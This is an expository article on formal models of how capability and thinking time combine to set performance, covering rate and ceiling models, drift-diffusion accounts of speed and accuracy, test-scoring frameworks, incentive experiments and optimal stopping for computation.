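# Formal models of returns to cognitive effort and thinking time

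## Capability, thinking time and what a return on thinking is

How well a person or machine does on a hard problem depends on how capable the thinker is and how long it thinks. A strong chess player usually finds a better move than a weak one, and both usually find better moves in ten minutes than in ten seconds. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have built formal models of how capability and thinking time together affect performance, and researchers have measured these effects in people, game programs and language models. How much doubling capability helps, compared with doubling thinking time, depends on what capability does for the thinker. The two help equally if capability only speeds up thinking, but extra time may add almost nothing if capability limits what the thinker can work out.

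Returns on thinking matter especially to people who forecast the pace of AI progress. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Whether it would follow depends on how much improvement each further unit of thought yields. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identifies it as the key issue. It sketches scenarios in which growth dies out, continues slowly or explodes, depending on the size of these returns. It also examines historical cases, including chess programs, chip-making and hominid evolution, finds several different patterns of returns, and concludes that nobody should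 expect a single law to cover them all.

### Performance as a function of two inputs

Let q(a, t) be the performance of a thinker with capability a after thinking for time t. Performance is some stated measure, such as the share of problems solved or a chess rating. Capability is what the thinker brings to the task before starting, which is skill and knowledge in a person and the quality of the trained model in an AI system. Time is the amount of thinking done on that one task. Hours are the natural unit for people, but researchers more often measure a machine's thinking in computation or tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one after another), because faster hardware performs more steps in an hour.

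The return to thinking time is the gain in q from a given increase in t, with a held fixed. The marginal return is the slope ∂q/∂t, which is the gain per unit of time for a small increase. The elasticity, (t/q)·∂q/∂t, is the percentage gain in q from 1% more time. Because elasticity has no units, it can be used to compare results from a study that measures time in hours with results from one that measures it in tokens.

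Returns diminish when the slope falls as t grows. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of making a plan. A plan made in one second may be weak, five minutes make it somewhat reasonable and a day makes it better, but by the end of a year the gains are very small, and a century of thinking would add hardly anything. Returns increase when the slope rises, as they would for a mathematician whose first nine hours on a proof produce nothing usable and whose tenth completes it.

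Logarithmic returns are a special case of diminishing returns, with the formula q = α + β·log₂ t. Each doubling of time adds β to q, so going from 1 hour to 2 raises q as much as going from 100 hours to 200. The marginal return is proportional to 1/t, and equal improvements require exponentially growing amounts of time.

Many tasks end in either success or failure, and q is then the probability of success, p. A probability cannot exceed 1, so gains in p have to shrink as p nears 1, however good the thinking is. Modellers often use the odds, p/(1 − p), instead. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1, 67% to about 2, and 80% to 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a 50% chance, has no upper or lower bound, and rises by about 0.69 each time the odds double. The same results can show diminishing returns on one of these scales and constant returns on another.

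The pairs (a, t) of capability and time that produce the same performance q form a curve, which economists call an isoquant. Its steepness, (∂q/∂a)/(∂q/∂t), is how much extra time makes up for a small loss of capability, per unit lost. If enough time can make up for any shortage of capability, the two inputs are substitutes. If the curve turns vertical at some level of capability, below which no amount of time is enough, they are complements at that point. Economists also call two inputs complements in a weaker sense, when more of one raises the marginal return to the other. Inputs can be substitutes in the first sense and still be complements in this weaker one.

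### A rate model and a ceiling model

In the first toy model, capability is a rate, a, and the odds of success after t hours of thinking are a·t/d, where d is the difficulty of the problem, set here at 4 hours. A thinker with a = 1 has a 50% chance of success after 4 hours and a 67% chance after 8. A thinker with a = 2 reaches 67% after 4 hours, and one with a = 0.01 reaches it after 800. Doubling capability always has the same effect as doubling thinking time, because the odds depend on a and t only through their product. Combinations of a and t that give equal performance therefore lie on a hyperbola.

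Here the odds of success are proportional to time, but the probability has diminishing returns. For a = 1, the first hour adds 20 percentage points and the ninth adds fewer than 3. Each doubling of time adds 0.69 to the logit, so returns are logarithmic on that scale. Capability and time substitute for each other without limit. They are complements in the weaker sense only while the chance of success is below 50%, where extra capability makes another hour more valuable. Above 50%, extra capability makes another hour less valuable.

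In the second toy model, capability sets a ceiling: q = c(1 − e^(−t/4)), where t is time in hours and c is capability. For example, a thinker might be able to solve only a fraction c of a pool of problems, and need four hours on average for each of those. If c = 0.3, the thinker has solved about 19% of the pool after 4 hours, 26% after 8 and 29% after 16, and never passes 30%.

The two minds in the opening question now get different scores. Starting from c = 0.3 and 4 hours, doubling the time raises the score from 19% to 26%, whereas doubling c raises it to 38%. In this model, doubling capability always doubles the score. Doubling the time multiplies it by 1 + e^(−t/4), which is close to 2 for very short sessions and close to 1 for long ones. Along the curve of equal performance at a score of 25%, the time needed grows without limit as c falls towards 0.25. A thinker with c = 0.6 needs 2.2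 hours, one with c = 0.3 needs 7.2, one with c = 0.26 needs 13, and one with c = 0.25 never reaches that score.

Yudkowsky thinks that some people probably do have a ceiling of this kind and cannot understand linear algebra at all. He grants that such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, but the person still wouldn't understand the right answers written on it. An immortal mouse, he adds, would meet the same formal standard and still get less from its thinking than a human does over any period that matters. These are thought experiments, not measurements, but they suggest that a ceiling in practice may be progress so slow that nobody will wait for it.

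### Telling the models apart

A single short test cannot separate the two models. When t is much smaller than 4 hours, e^(−t/4) is close to 1 − t/4, so the ceiling model reduces to roughly c·t/4. The rate model with d = 4 reduces to roughly a·t/4. Those are the same straight line with a different letter in front. Suppose a tester gives a thinker one hour per problem and sees a success rate of 6.6%. A ceiling thinker with c = 0.3 fits that result, and so does a rate thinker with a = 0.284. Their futures differ a good deal:

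| Hours per problem | Rate model, a = 0.284 | Ceiling model, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 22.1% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 36.2% | 25.9% |
| 24 | 63.0% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 30.0% |

At two hours the gap is 0.6 percentage points, and the tester would need about ten thousand problems to distinguish it from sampling noise. At 24 hours one or two dozen would be enough, so varying the time makes the gap much easier to detect than adding problems does.

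A flat stretch in the results is still weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Suppose a pure rate thinker with a = 1 faces a pool in which 30% of the problems have a difficulty of 4 hours and the other 70% have a difficulty of 4,000 hours. The success rate is 26% after a day, 31% after 100 hours and 65% after 4,000 hours. Anyone who stopped at 100 hours would report a ceiling at about 30%. A test can therefore rule out steady progress over the times it covers, but it cannot establish that more time would never help.

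### Serial and parallel thinking

Both toy models treat time as one quantity, but eight hours of thought may mean one person working for eight hours or eight people working for one hour each. Serial thinking proceeds in steps that build on earlier steps, while parallel thinking consists of independent attempts made at the same time. Yudkowsky describes the economic resource of time as "serial causal depth". In his example, somebody has to finish discovering electricity before anybody can invent the transistor, and hiring more inventors does not remove the wait.

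*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of steps. A batch of easy puzzles may need as much total computation as a single hard one, but only the batch can be solved faster with more processors.

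Liu and colleagues define inherently serial problems using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's width is roughly the amount of work it does at once, and its depth is the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another. A problem is parallel if some family of circuits solves it with a width that grows no faster than a power of the input size and a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. Extra width can sometimes make up for less depth, but often only if the width grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues caution that the definition concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice. They add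 that a parallel approximation may be good enough even when computing the exact answer in parallel isn't feasible.

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that parallel thinking can never do better than serial thinking at equal total computation. A serial thinker can make the same attempts one after another, and may also learn from the early ones. Parallel thinking finishes sooner, which is often what people care about.

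The usual formula for parallel attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds when each has chance p. It assumes that somebody can recognise the success. When p differs between problems, the formula must be applied to each problem separately, not to the average. The ceiling thinker has no chance on 70% of the pool and about a 22% chance per hour on the rest, which gives a one-hour score of 6.6%. Eight one-hour tries solve 86% of the reachable problems, or 26% of the whole pool. Using the 6.6% average as p would instead give 42%, well above the 30% that this thinker can ever reach. Eight serial hours also gave 26%, because in this model no hour builds on the one before.

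A 1999 chess game set many people thinking in parallel against one highly capable player. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 participants, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. He won after 62 moves and four months. In Yudkowsky's account, the team played far better than its best members could have individually, but its size did not make up for Kasparov's skill. However, Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion during the game, and Yudkowsky added in an update that this substantially weakens the evidence.

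### One published definition of thinking

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) defines a return of this kind for machine-learning models. Its models score how well a candidate prediction fits its context and then improve the candidate in small steps. The return, which the paper calls "System 2 Thinking", is the expected percentage gain in performance when a model uses more function evaluations than the minimum it needs to give any valid prediction. One forward pass through the network counts as one evaluation. In symbols, the return is the average over problems x of P(x, θ, F)/P(x, θ, F₀) − 1, where P is performance, θ is the fixed model, F is the number of evaluations and F₀ is the minimum.

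By this measure, their models improved by as much as 29% with extra passes, while a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, could not improve its prediction of a given token at all. Performance was measured by perplexity, which reflects prediction error on text. Lower perplexity is better, so the sign in the formula has to be reversed. The models were small, none trained with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and how well the result applies to large systems is unknown.

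The definition holds capability fixed, as a return to thinking time should. But because it divides by the model's own starting score, it can make a thinker near its limit appear to have the higher return. Going from 4 hours to 8 in the toy models raises the score of the rate thinker with a = 1 by 33% and that of the ceiling thinker with c = 0.3 by 37%, yet the ceiling thinker can then gain only four more percentage points, however long it thinks.

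Counting passes also does not distinguish serial from parallel work. In one test on out-of-distribution text (text unlike the training data), refining a single prediction for longer improved perplexity by 7.2%, and adding a choice among several candidates raised the gain to 18.7%. Both methods count as thinking under the definition, though the second can spread its work over many processors. Because θ never changes, the formula also cannot be used to calculate how many extra passes a weaker model would need to match a stronger one, or whether any number would be enough.

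## How ability and time limits determine accuracy

Psychologists have long studied how much extra time a weaker thinker needs to match a stronger one, and whether any amount is enough. Their models usually describe one person working on one problem for a period ranging from less than a second to a few minutes.

### Ability at unlimited time

Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, motivation, and speed*, described the probability that a person completes a mental task as a surface over difficulty and time. The probability rises with more time and falls with greater difficulty. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have a one-half probability of completing the task given infinite time. In his account, motivation changes how fast someone works but not the level they can reach.

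Thurstone's definition bases ability on the level at which a person's chance of solving a problem stops rising with more time. In the earlier rate model, every thinker eventually solves every problem, so thinkers with a = 1 and a = 0.01 would both have infinite ability under this definition. It can rank people only if their chances of success level off below certainty on some problems.

One simple surface that fits the definition is p = (1 − e^(−rt))/(1 + e^(d−θ)), where p is the chance of having solved the problem, θ is ability, d is difficulty, t is time in minutes and r is a working rate that depends on motivation. (The formula is an illustration, not Thurstone's own.) Suppose Ann has θ = 6 and r = 0.25, Ben has θ = 5 and r = 0.5, and both attempt a problem with d = 5. After two minutes Ben leads by 32% to 29%, so a two-minute test ranks him above Ann even though her ability is higher.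 Ann leads by 46% to 43% after four minutes and by 73% to 50% after twenty.

### Accumulating noisy evidence

Thurstone's definition does not explain why accuracy rises with time. One explanation, from the drift-diffusion model, is that each piece of evidence is unreliable, but the errors tend to cancel as the thinker collects more.

*The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy* (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005) applied the model to judgments of motion. An observer watches dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest jump at random, and has to name the shared direction. Any single instant gives only weak evidence of the direction, so the observer adds up the evidence over time.

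We can model this by dividing time into short steps of length Δt. In each step the evidence changes by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean vΔt and variance σ²Δt, where v is the drift rate and σ is the size of the noise. Positive values favour the correct answer. The means of the steps add, and so do the variances, because the steps are independent. After time t the total therefore has mean vt and variance σ²t, and so a standard deviation of σ√t.

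Now impose a deadline t, at which the observer picks whichever answer the total favours. The answer is correct if the total is above zero. Its mean lies vt/(σ√t) standard deviations above zero, so

accuracy = Φ(v√t/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With v = σ = 1, accuracy is 69% at t = 0.25, 84% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 4.

Doubling v has the same effect on accuracy as quadrupling t. A thinker with v = 2 reaches 98% accuracy at t = 1, while a thinker with v = 1 needs until t = 4. This is because the signal grows in proportion to time but the noise grows only with its square root, so quadrupling the time doubles the ratio of signal to noise. Palmer and colleagues set v/σ equal to kx, where x is the strength of the motion and k is the observer's sensitivity, which is the capability in this task. An observer with half the sensitivity needs four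 times as long to reach the same accuracy.

Capability still acts as a rate in this model, because anyone with a positive drift can get as close to perfect accuracy as they like by taking longer. But a thinker with a tenth of the capability needs a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy, compared with ten times as long in the earlier rate model.

The gain in the probability of being right from each extra unit of time shrinks from the start, but the gain in the logit of that probability becomes nearly constant. With v = σ = 1, each unit of time adds an average of 0.70 to the logit between t = 1 and t = 4, 0.57 between 4 and 9, and 0.54 between 9 and 16, and the gain per unit approaches 0.5. The odds of success therefore eventually grow exponentially with time, whereas in the earlier rate model they grew linearly. So the assumption that capability is a rate does not by itself imply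 logarithmic returns on the logit scale.

Everything above depends on the noise being independent from step to step and the drift staying constant. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, describe constant drift as an assumption about "the second or two" that a decision takes. That assumption is much less plausible for an afternoon spent on a proof, where a person may go over the same mistaken step many times and learn nothing new.

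### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

People often choose when to answer. In the version of the model for this case, the thinker stops as soon as the total evidence reaches either +b or −b, and gives the correct answer at +b and the wrong one at −b.

Two averages are enough to derive the results. Write U for the total evidence and P for the chance of stopping at +b. The quantity e^(−2vU/σ²) starts at 1, and the normal distribution of the steps keeps its average at 1 however long the process runs. At the moment of stopping, therefore, P·e^(−2vb/σ²) + (1 − P)·e^(2vb/σ²) = 1, and solving for P gives

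accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2vb/σ²)).

For the time, note that evidence arrives at an average rate of v, so the average total at stopping equals v times the mean decision time. That average total is also b·P − b·(1 − P), or b(2P − 1). Equating the two and substituting for P gives

mean decision time = (b/v)·tanh(vb/σ²).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. For v = σ = 1, the formulas give the following values, set beside the accuracy of a thinker who uses the same average time on every problem:

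| Bound b | Accuracy with bounds | Mean decision time | Accuracy with a fixed deadline of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 68% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 81% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 92% |

Stopping once the evidence is strong enough works better than stopping at a fixed time because it doesn't waste time on trials where the early evidence is clear. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, describes the drift-diffusion procedure as statistically optimal for a choice between two alternatives, meaning that it is the most accurate procedure for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy.

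The bound b represents caution. Raising it makes the thinker slower and more accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Raising the drift v makes the thinker both faster and more accurate. With b = 1, going from v = 1 to v = 2 raises accuracy from 88% to 98% and cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.48. A slow answer may therefore come from either a weak thinker or a careful one. Equal accuracy requires equal vb, and the mean time is then proportional to 1/v². As before, a thinker with half the drift takes four times as long on average to reach the same accuracy.

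Because v affects both response time and accuracy, the diffusion model makes a testable prediction about how they relate. The motion strength at which mean response time is halfway between its slowest and fastest values should be about 3.5 times the strength at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfection. In a rival model, the observer waits for one sufficiently convincing moment instead of accumulating evidence, and one version of that model predicts a ratio of 1. Palmer and colleagues report that their experiments showed the close coupling of time and accuracy that the diffusion model predicts. The difference between the models bears on serial thinking, because waiting for one convincing moment amounts to a series of independent attempts, while accumulation keeps the evidence from earlier moments.

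The model is less successful at fully explaining the effects of hurrying. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes effects that the model cannot reproduce if an instruction to hurry changes only b.

### Evidence that points nowhere or the wrong way

If v = 0, accuracy is 50% whatever the deadline or bound. The mean decision time is b²/σ², which is longer than for any other drift. With b = 2 and σ = 1, the thinker spends 4 units of time on a problem where thinking doesn't help, compared with 1.93 when v = 1. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* points out that someone trying to earn as much as possible per unit of time should gather little or no evidence when v = 0, though a thinker who has to decide how long to think may not know that the drift is zero.

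When drift is negative, more thinking time lowers accuracy. This might describe a trick question where the obvious line of reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The same formulas apply, and with v = −1 and σ = 1, accuracy falls from 31% at t = 0.25 to 16% at t = 1 and 2% at t = 4. More caution also lowers accuracy, from 27% at b = 0.5 to 2% at b = 2.

On a mixed set of problems, these cases put a ceiling on accuracy. If 60% of the problems have v = 1 and the other 40% have v = 0, accuracy approaches 80% as time increases. Accuracy can also peak and then decline. If half the problems have v = 2 and half have v = −0.5, accuracy is 62% at t = 0.25, 64% at t = 1, 58% at t = 4 and 51% at t = 16. Accuracy falls because the thinker soon solves the easy problems, and further thought replaces correct guesses on the others with wrong answers.

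In this model, capability therefore determines both whether the drift is positive and how large it is. Extra time can make up for a small drift only if the drift is positive, and halving the drift then quadruples the time needed for the same accuracy.

### Separate scores for ability and speed

Tests of reasoning usually put many questions to each person and, if a computer runs them, record a time as well as an answer. van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, models the two records separately and gives each person two parameters, ability θ and speed τ. In a simple form of the model,

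logit of the chance of a correct answer to question j = θ − β_j,

ln(time on question j) = λ_j − τ + noise.

Here β_j is the question's difficulty and λ_j is how long it tends to take. These are separate because a question can be easy but slow to answer, such as a long sum. Raising θ by 0.69 doubles the odds of success on every question, and raising τ by 0.69 halves the typical time on every question.

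The framework is called hierarchical because it has a second level, which describes how θ and τ vary together across test takers. Their correlation, ρ, is estimated from the data and can be positive, negative or zero. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) places the framework in the tradition of separate models for times and answers, joined only at this second level.

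The equation for accuracy does not include time, so the model does not predict how much better Ann would do with another ten minutes. Her θ describes her accuracy at the pace she actually kept. If she hurried, her τ would rise and her θ would probably fall, even in a population where ρ is positive and quicker people are generally more accurate. Because a correlation between people can have the opposite sign from the speed-accuracy trade-off within each person, ρ does not measure the return to thinking time.

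The model also assumes that, once θ and τ are known, the time someone spent on a question doesn't help predict whether they answered it correctly. This assumption often fails in real test data. One possible reason is that people change pace or strategy partway through.

For most of the last century, evidence suggested that people who responded faster were also more able, but this relationship can reverse on harder questions. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 participants that found strong negative correlations between general intelligence and reaction time. Those reaction-time tasks are so simple that almost everyone would get them right with enough time.

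### Who takes longer on hard problems

Schirner and colleagues used data from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had taken a test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged in order of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. They had also taken two simple tests of processing speed, one on sorting cards and one on comparing patterns. The correlations between individuals were:

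| | Speed at card sorting | Speed at comparing patterns | Median time per correct puzzle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence (g) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Number of puzzles solved | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Median time per correct puzzle answer | 0.03 | −0.04 | |

Positive numbers mean faster in the two speed columns but slower in the last column. People who scored well were faster on the simple tests and slower on the puzzles. In the bottom row, the time people took on the puzzles was almost unrelated to their speed on simple tasks. These are correlations between raw scores and times, not estimates of van der Linden's ρ, but they are evidence against the idea that one speed parameter could describe a person across all kinds of test.

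The 0.72 figure is partly an artefact of how the test ends. It stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reach harder questions, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each question separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions and more slowly on the remaining sixteen.

The drift-diffusion model can produce this crossover, but only if the higher scorers are also more cautious, with a higher bound b. Differences in drift are not enough, because on very hard problems every drift is close to zero and the mean time is close to b²/σ², so thinkers with equal bounds take about equally long. In a made-up example with σ = 1, the weaker thinker has sensitivity 1 and b = 1, and the more capable one has sensitivity 2 and b = 1.5. On an easy problem (x = 2), the more capable thinker takes 0.38 on average and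 the weaker one 0.48. On a hard problem (x = 0.2), the more capable thinker takes 2.0 and gets 77% right, while the weaker one takes 1.0 and gets 60% right. Raising only the weaker thinker's bound to 1.5 would increase the average time on the hard problem to 2.2 and the score to 65%, which closes 5 points of the 17-point gap.

We cannot use the Connectome data to divide the real gap in this way, because nobody made the participants speed up or slow down. The low scorers might have done better with more time, or they might have stopped early because they sensed they were making no progress. The comparison also includes only correct answers. A weak solver's few correct answers to hard questions probably include some quick lucky guesses, which would lower that group's average time for reasons unrelated to careful thought.

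Schirner and colleagues also built simulated brain networks for 650 of the participants, and proposed that greater synchrony between regions lets a decision circuit gather evidence for longer. Across individuals, average connectivity correlated only weakly with the time per correct puzzle answer (0.13, or less than 2% of the variation). The correlations were much larger when participants were averaged in groups. With one pair of brain regions, the groups' puzzle scores correlated at 0.77 with simulated accuracy and at 0.69 with simulated decision time. Across all 90 pairs the team tried, the correlation with puzzle scores was significant in 57 for time and in 19 for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that many other mechanisms could fit the same data.

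### Skill and effort in experiments with pay

Researchers who observe who takes longer learn little about what would happen if the same person tried harder. Economists can influence effort directly by paying for good answers. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied the pay. They treat performance as the output of two inputs, cognitive capital (the skills, rules and strategies someone brings to a task) and labour (the mental effort spent on it). Each task has its own production function, or rule for how the inputs combine.

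Capital and labour are sometimes substitutes. In Camerer and Hogarth's example, the stagecoach problem, the aim is to find the cheapest route across a network of towns. Someone without the right method can list every route and add up the costs. Someone who knows dynamic programming works backwards from the destination and keeps only the best onward route from each town. Both get the right answer. If the journey passes through five stages with three towns in each, and roads join every town to all those in the next stage, there are 243 routes to add up but only 42 roads to examine. With ten stages, there are 59,049 routes and 87 roads. The skill reduces the labour by a factor of about 6 in the smaller problem and nearly 700 in the larger, so the exchange rate between capability and time varies even within one type of puzzle.

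Camerer and Hogarth found that higher pay most often had no effect on average performance, though it often made responses less variable. Pay helped most where extra effort could improve people's answers. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 accounting controls. Those on performance pay worked about three minutes (16%) longer and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When people only had to recognise the items on a list, performance pay raised the score only slightly, from 15.8 to 16.3.

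Other tasks were too easy or too hard for extra effort to improve performance. Kahneman and colleagues asked people to remember four digits and add 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay made their pupils dilate more, a sign of greater effort, but did not improve accuracy, because people were already right 88% of the time at low pay. In a bidding problem that Samuelson and Bazerman used, finding the best bid was so hard that playing for real money brought people no closer to it.

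A study of judgment problems by Awasthi and Pratt is the clearest sign that skill and effort can be complements. With pay, participants spent 5.7 minutes instead of 4.2, and the share making errors fell from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation, which Camerer and Hogarth treat as one measure of intelligence, the share fell from 44% to 21%. The others did not improve. Extra effort therefore helped the high scorers much more than the average for the whole group would suggest.

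Pay sometimes made performance worse. Glucksberg gave people an easy or a hard version of a candle puzzle, the easy one including a visual clue. In the easy version, prizes raised the number of solutions from 26 to 30 and cut the average time from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. In the hard version, solutions fell from 22 to 16 and the time rose from 7.4 minutes to 11.1. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that trying harder at such puzzles may keep people from seeing the unorthodox answer. That resembles a negative drift, where more work on the obvious approach takes the thinker further from the solution. But Glucksberg's prizes went to the fastest solvers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of effort from that of time pressure.

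In another study, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants with a financial incentive tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment, and did worse than participants without an incentive.

Camerer and Hogarth did not draw their studies at random, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay. Pay is also an indirect way to measure returns to thinking. It may have no effect even where harder thinking would help, because it may not make people think harder. Volunteers, for example, may already be trying their best.

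Most of the experiments also lasted only about an hour, which in effect held capital fixed. Even so, Camerer and Hogarth cite a few experiments where one earlier session of experience had about the same effect as at least tripling the incentive. Outside the laboratory, people who want better answers can take a class, ask for advice or practise for years, so they spend some of their time raising their capability instead of working on the problem in front of them.

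## Deciding when more thinking is worth its cost

Thinking takes time that could go to something else, so a thinker needs a way to decide when to stop. Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1980s because many programs had to act before they could finish a full calculation. Their models start with a curve showing how the answer improves as the program runs, then subtract a penalty for the time it takes.

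### Performance profiles

In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Eric Horvitz developed similar ideas at about the same time, and Shlomo Zilberstein later worked out how to combine such programs into larger systems.

Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 is a small example. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess x with the average of x and 2/x. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216, and the true value is about 1.414214. Someone who stops after two steps still has a usable answer.

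A performance profile plots the expected quality of the answer against run time. For a fixed program a, it is q(a, t) as a function of run time t. Researchers usually estimate it from a set of representative problems, so progress on any single problem can look quite different. The shape of the curve depends on the measure of quality. In Newton's method, for example, each step removes less error than the one before (0.33, then 0.083, then 0.0025) but adds more correct decimal places.

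A contract algorithm, in contrast, must be given its run time in advance. A route planner with a ten-minute contract might use the finest map grid it can search in ten minutes, and have no route after nine. Anyone who doesn't know the deadline can still use such a program by running it for 1 minute, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeping the last finished answer. At worst, the interruption comes just before the 8-minute run ends, when nearly 15 minutes have passed and the best answer is from the 4-minute run. Not knowing the deadline is therefore no worse than having a quarter of the time. If returns are logarithmic, the loss is at most the gain from two doublings of run time.

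### The best time to stop

Suppose the chance of solving a problem within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt), where the rate r is the thinker's capability on that problem. A solution is worth M = 100 and each hour costs c = 10. The thinker fixes t in advance and finds out only afterwards whether the solution works. The net value is

100(1 − e^(−rt)) − 10t.

The marginal return, Mr·e^(−rt), falls as t grows, and thinking pays until it has fallen to c. The best stopping time is therefore

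t* = ln(Mr/c)/r.

If Mr is below c, the thinker shouldn't start, because even the first minute costs more than it brings in.

| Rate r | Best thinking time (hours) | Chance of success | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 50% | 15 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 63% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% | 48 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% | 67 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 98% | 90 |

As capability increases, the best thinking time rises from zero to a peak of about 3.7 hours, where Mr/c equals e (about 2.72), and then falls. Higher capability makes the early hours more productive, so a problem that wasn't worth starting becomes worth several hours. It also brings success close to certainty sooner, so later hours add less. A more capable mind should therefore think longer than a weaker one about problems just within its reach, and for less time about easy ones. The higher scorers in Schirner and colleagues' puzzle data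 roughly followed this pattern, although the task didn't penalize them for taking longer.

The drop in the best thinking time as capability rises on easy problems depends on treating capability as a rate. In the earlier ceiling model, where capability is the ceiling, now written as k, more capability never shortens the best thinking time. That time is 4·ln(2.5k), which is zero for k = 0.4, 1.6 hours for k = 0.6 and 3.7 hours for k = 1.

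The thinker may also be able to recognise a solution and stop as soon as they find one. In the rate version, an hour of failure then gives no reason to stop, because the chance of success in the next hour is the same. The thinker should never start if r is below 0.1, and should continue until the problem is solved if r is above it. Solving it takes 1/r hours on average, which is nearly 10 hours for r just above 0.1, 5 hours for r = 0.2 and 1 hour for r = 1. The thinker therefore still spends longest on problems that are only just worth attempting. Being able to recognise a solution also raises the net value, from 15 to 50 at r = 0.2.

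In practice, thinkers rarely know r, and failing for a long time suggests that they may be unable to solve the problem. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. The odds that the problem is solvable start at 1 and fall to e^(−0.5t) after t hours without success. More thinking is no longer worthwhile once the odds reach 1/4, which happens after about 2.8 hours. People who leave AI agents working on a task for hours face the same choice about when to give up.

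### When the cost is delay

Sometimes the main cost of thinking is that everything else has to wait. Suppose someone has to place an all-or-nothing bet, winning M if they are right and losing M if they are wrong. Their chance of being right starts at 50% and approaches 95%, closing half the remaining gap every ten years, so

p(t) = 0.95 − 0.45e^(−kt), with k = 0.069 per year.

If each year of thinking costs $50,000, the best time is 3.2 years for a stake of $1 million and 36 years for a stake of $10 million. If the cost is instead that the winnings miss out on growth at a rate g, the thinker maximises (2p − 1)·M·e^(−gt). The stake M multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on the best time, which is ln(1 + k/g)/k. That gives 9 years if g is 8% a year and 3 years if g is 30%.

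These answers depend on an assumed learning curve that nobody has measured. The table below uses different curves but keeps the 95% limit and the ten years needed to close half the initial gap. In the slow-tail curve, the gap remaining after t years is proportional to 1/(1 + t/10). In the slow-start curve, the thinker needs two insights, one after the other, and each arrives at random at the same rate.

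| Assumed curve | Best time, g = 8% | Best time, g = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, starting at 50% | 9.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Slow tail, starting at 50% | 7.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Slow start, starting at 50% | 11.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Exponential, starting at 40% | 11.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Exponential, starting at 60% | 5.4 years | 0 |

At 30% growth, thinking is no longer worthwhile if the starting chance rises from 50% to 60%. A 50% bet is worth nothing on the first day, so a short delay loses almost nothing, but a 60% bet already has value, which delay reduces. To get practical advice from this formula, people would need to know their starting chance to within a few percentage points.

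### The value of a computation

So far the thinker has mostly worked from an average curve. It is often better to decide whether to keep thinking based on what the thinking has revealed so far, as the drift-diffusion thinker did by stopping once the evidence was strong enough. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such decisions around 1990, treating each computation as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The thinker stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

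For example, a chess player estimates the chance of winning at 60% with move A and 55% with move B. A closer look at B will change that move's estimate to either 45% or 65%, with equal probability. Half the time the player will switch to B and gain 5 percentage points, so the look adds 2.5 points on average, before accounting for the time and effort it takes. If the look could only change B's estimate to 52% or 58%, it would add nothing, because the player would choose A either way.

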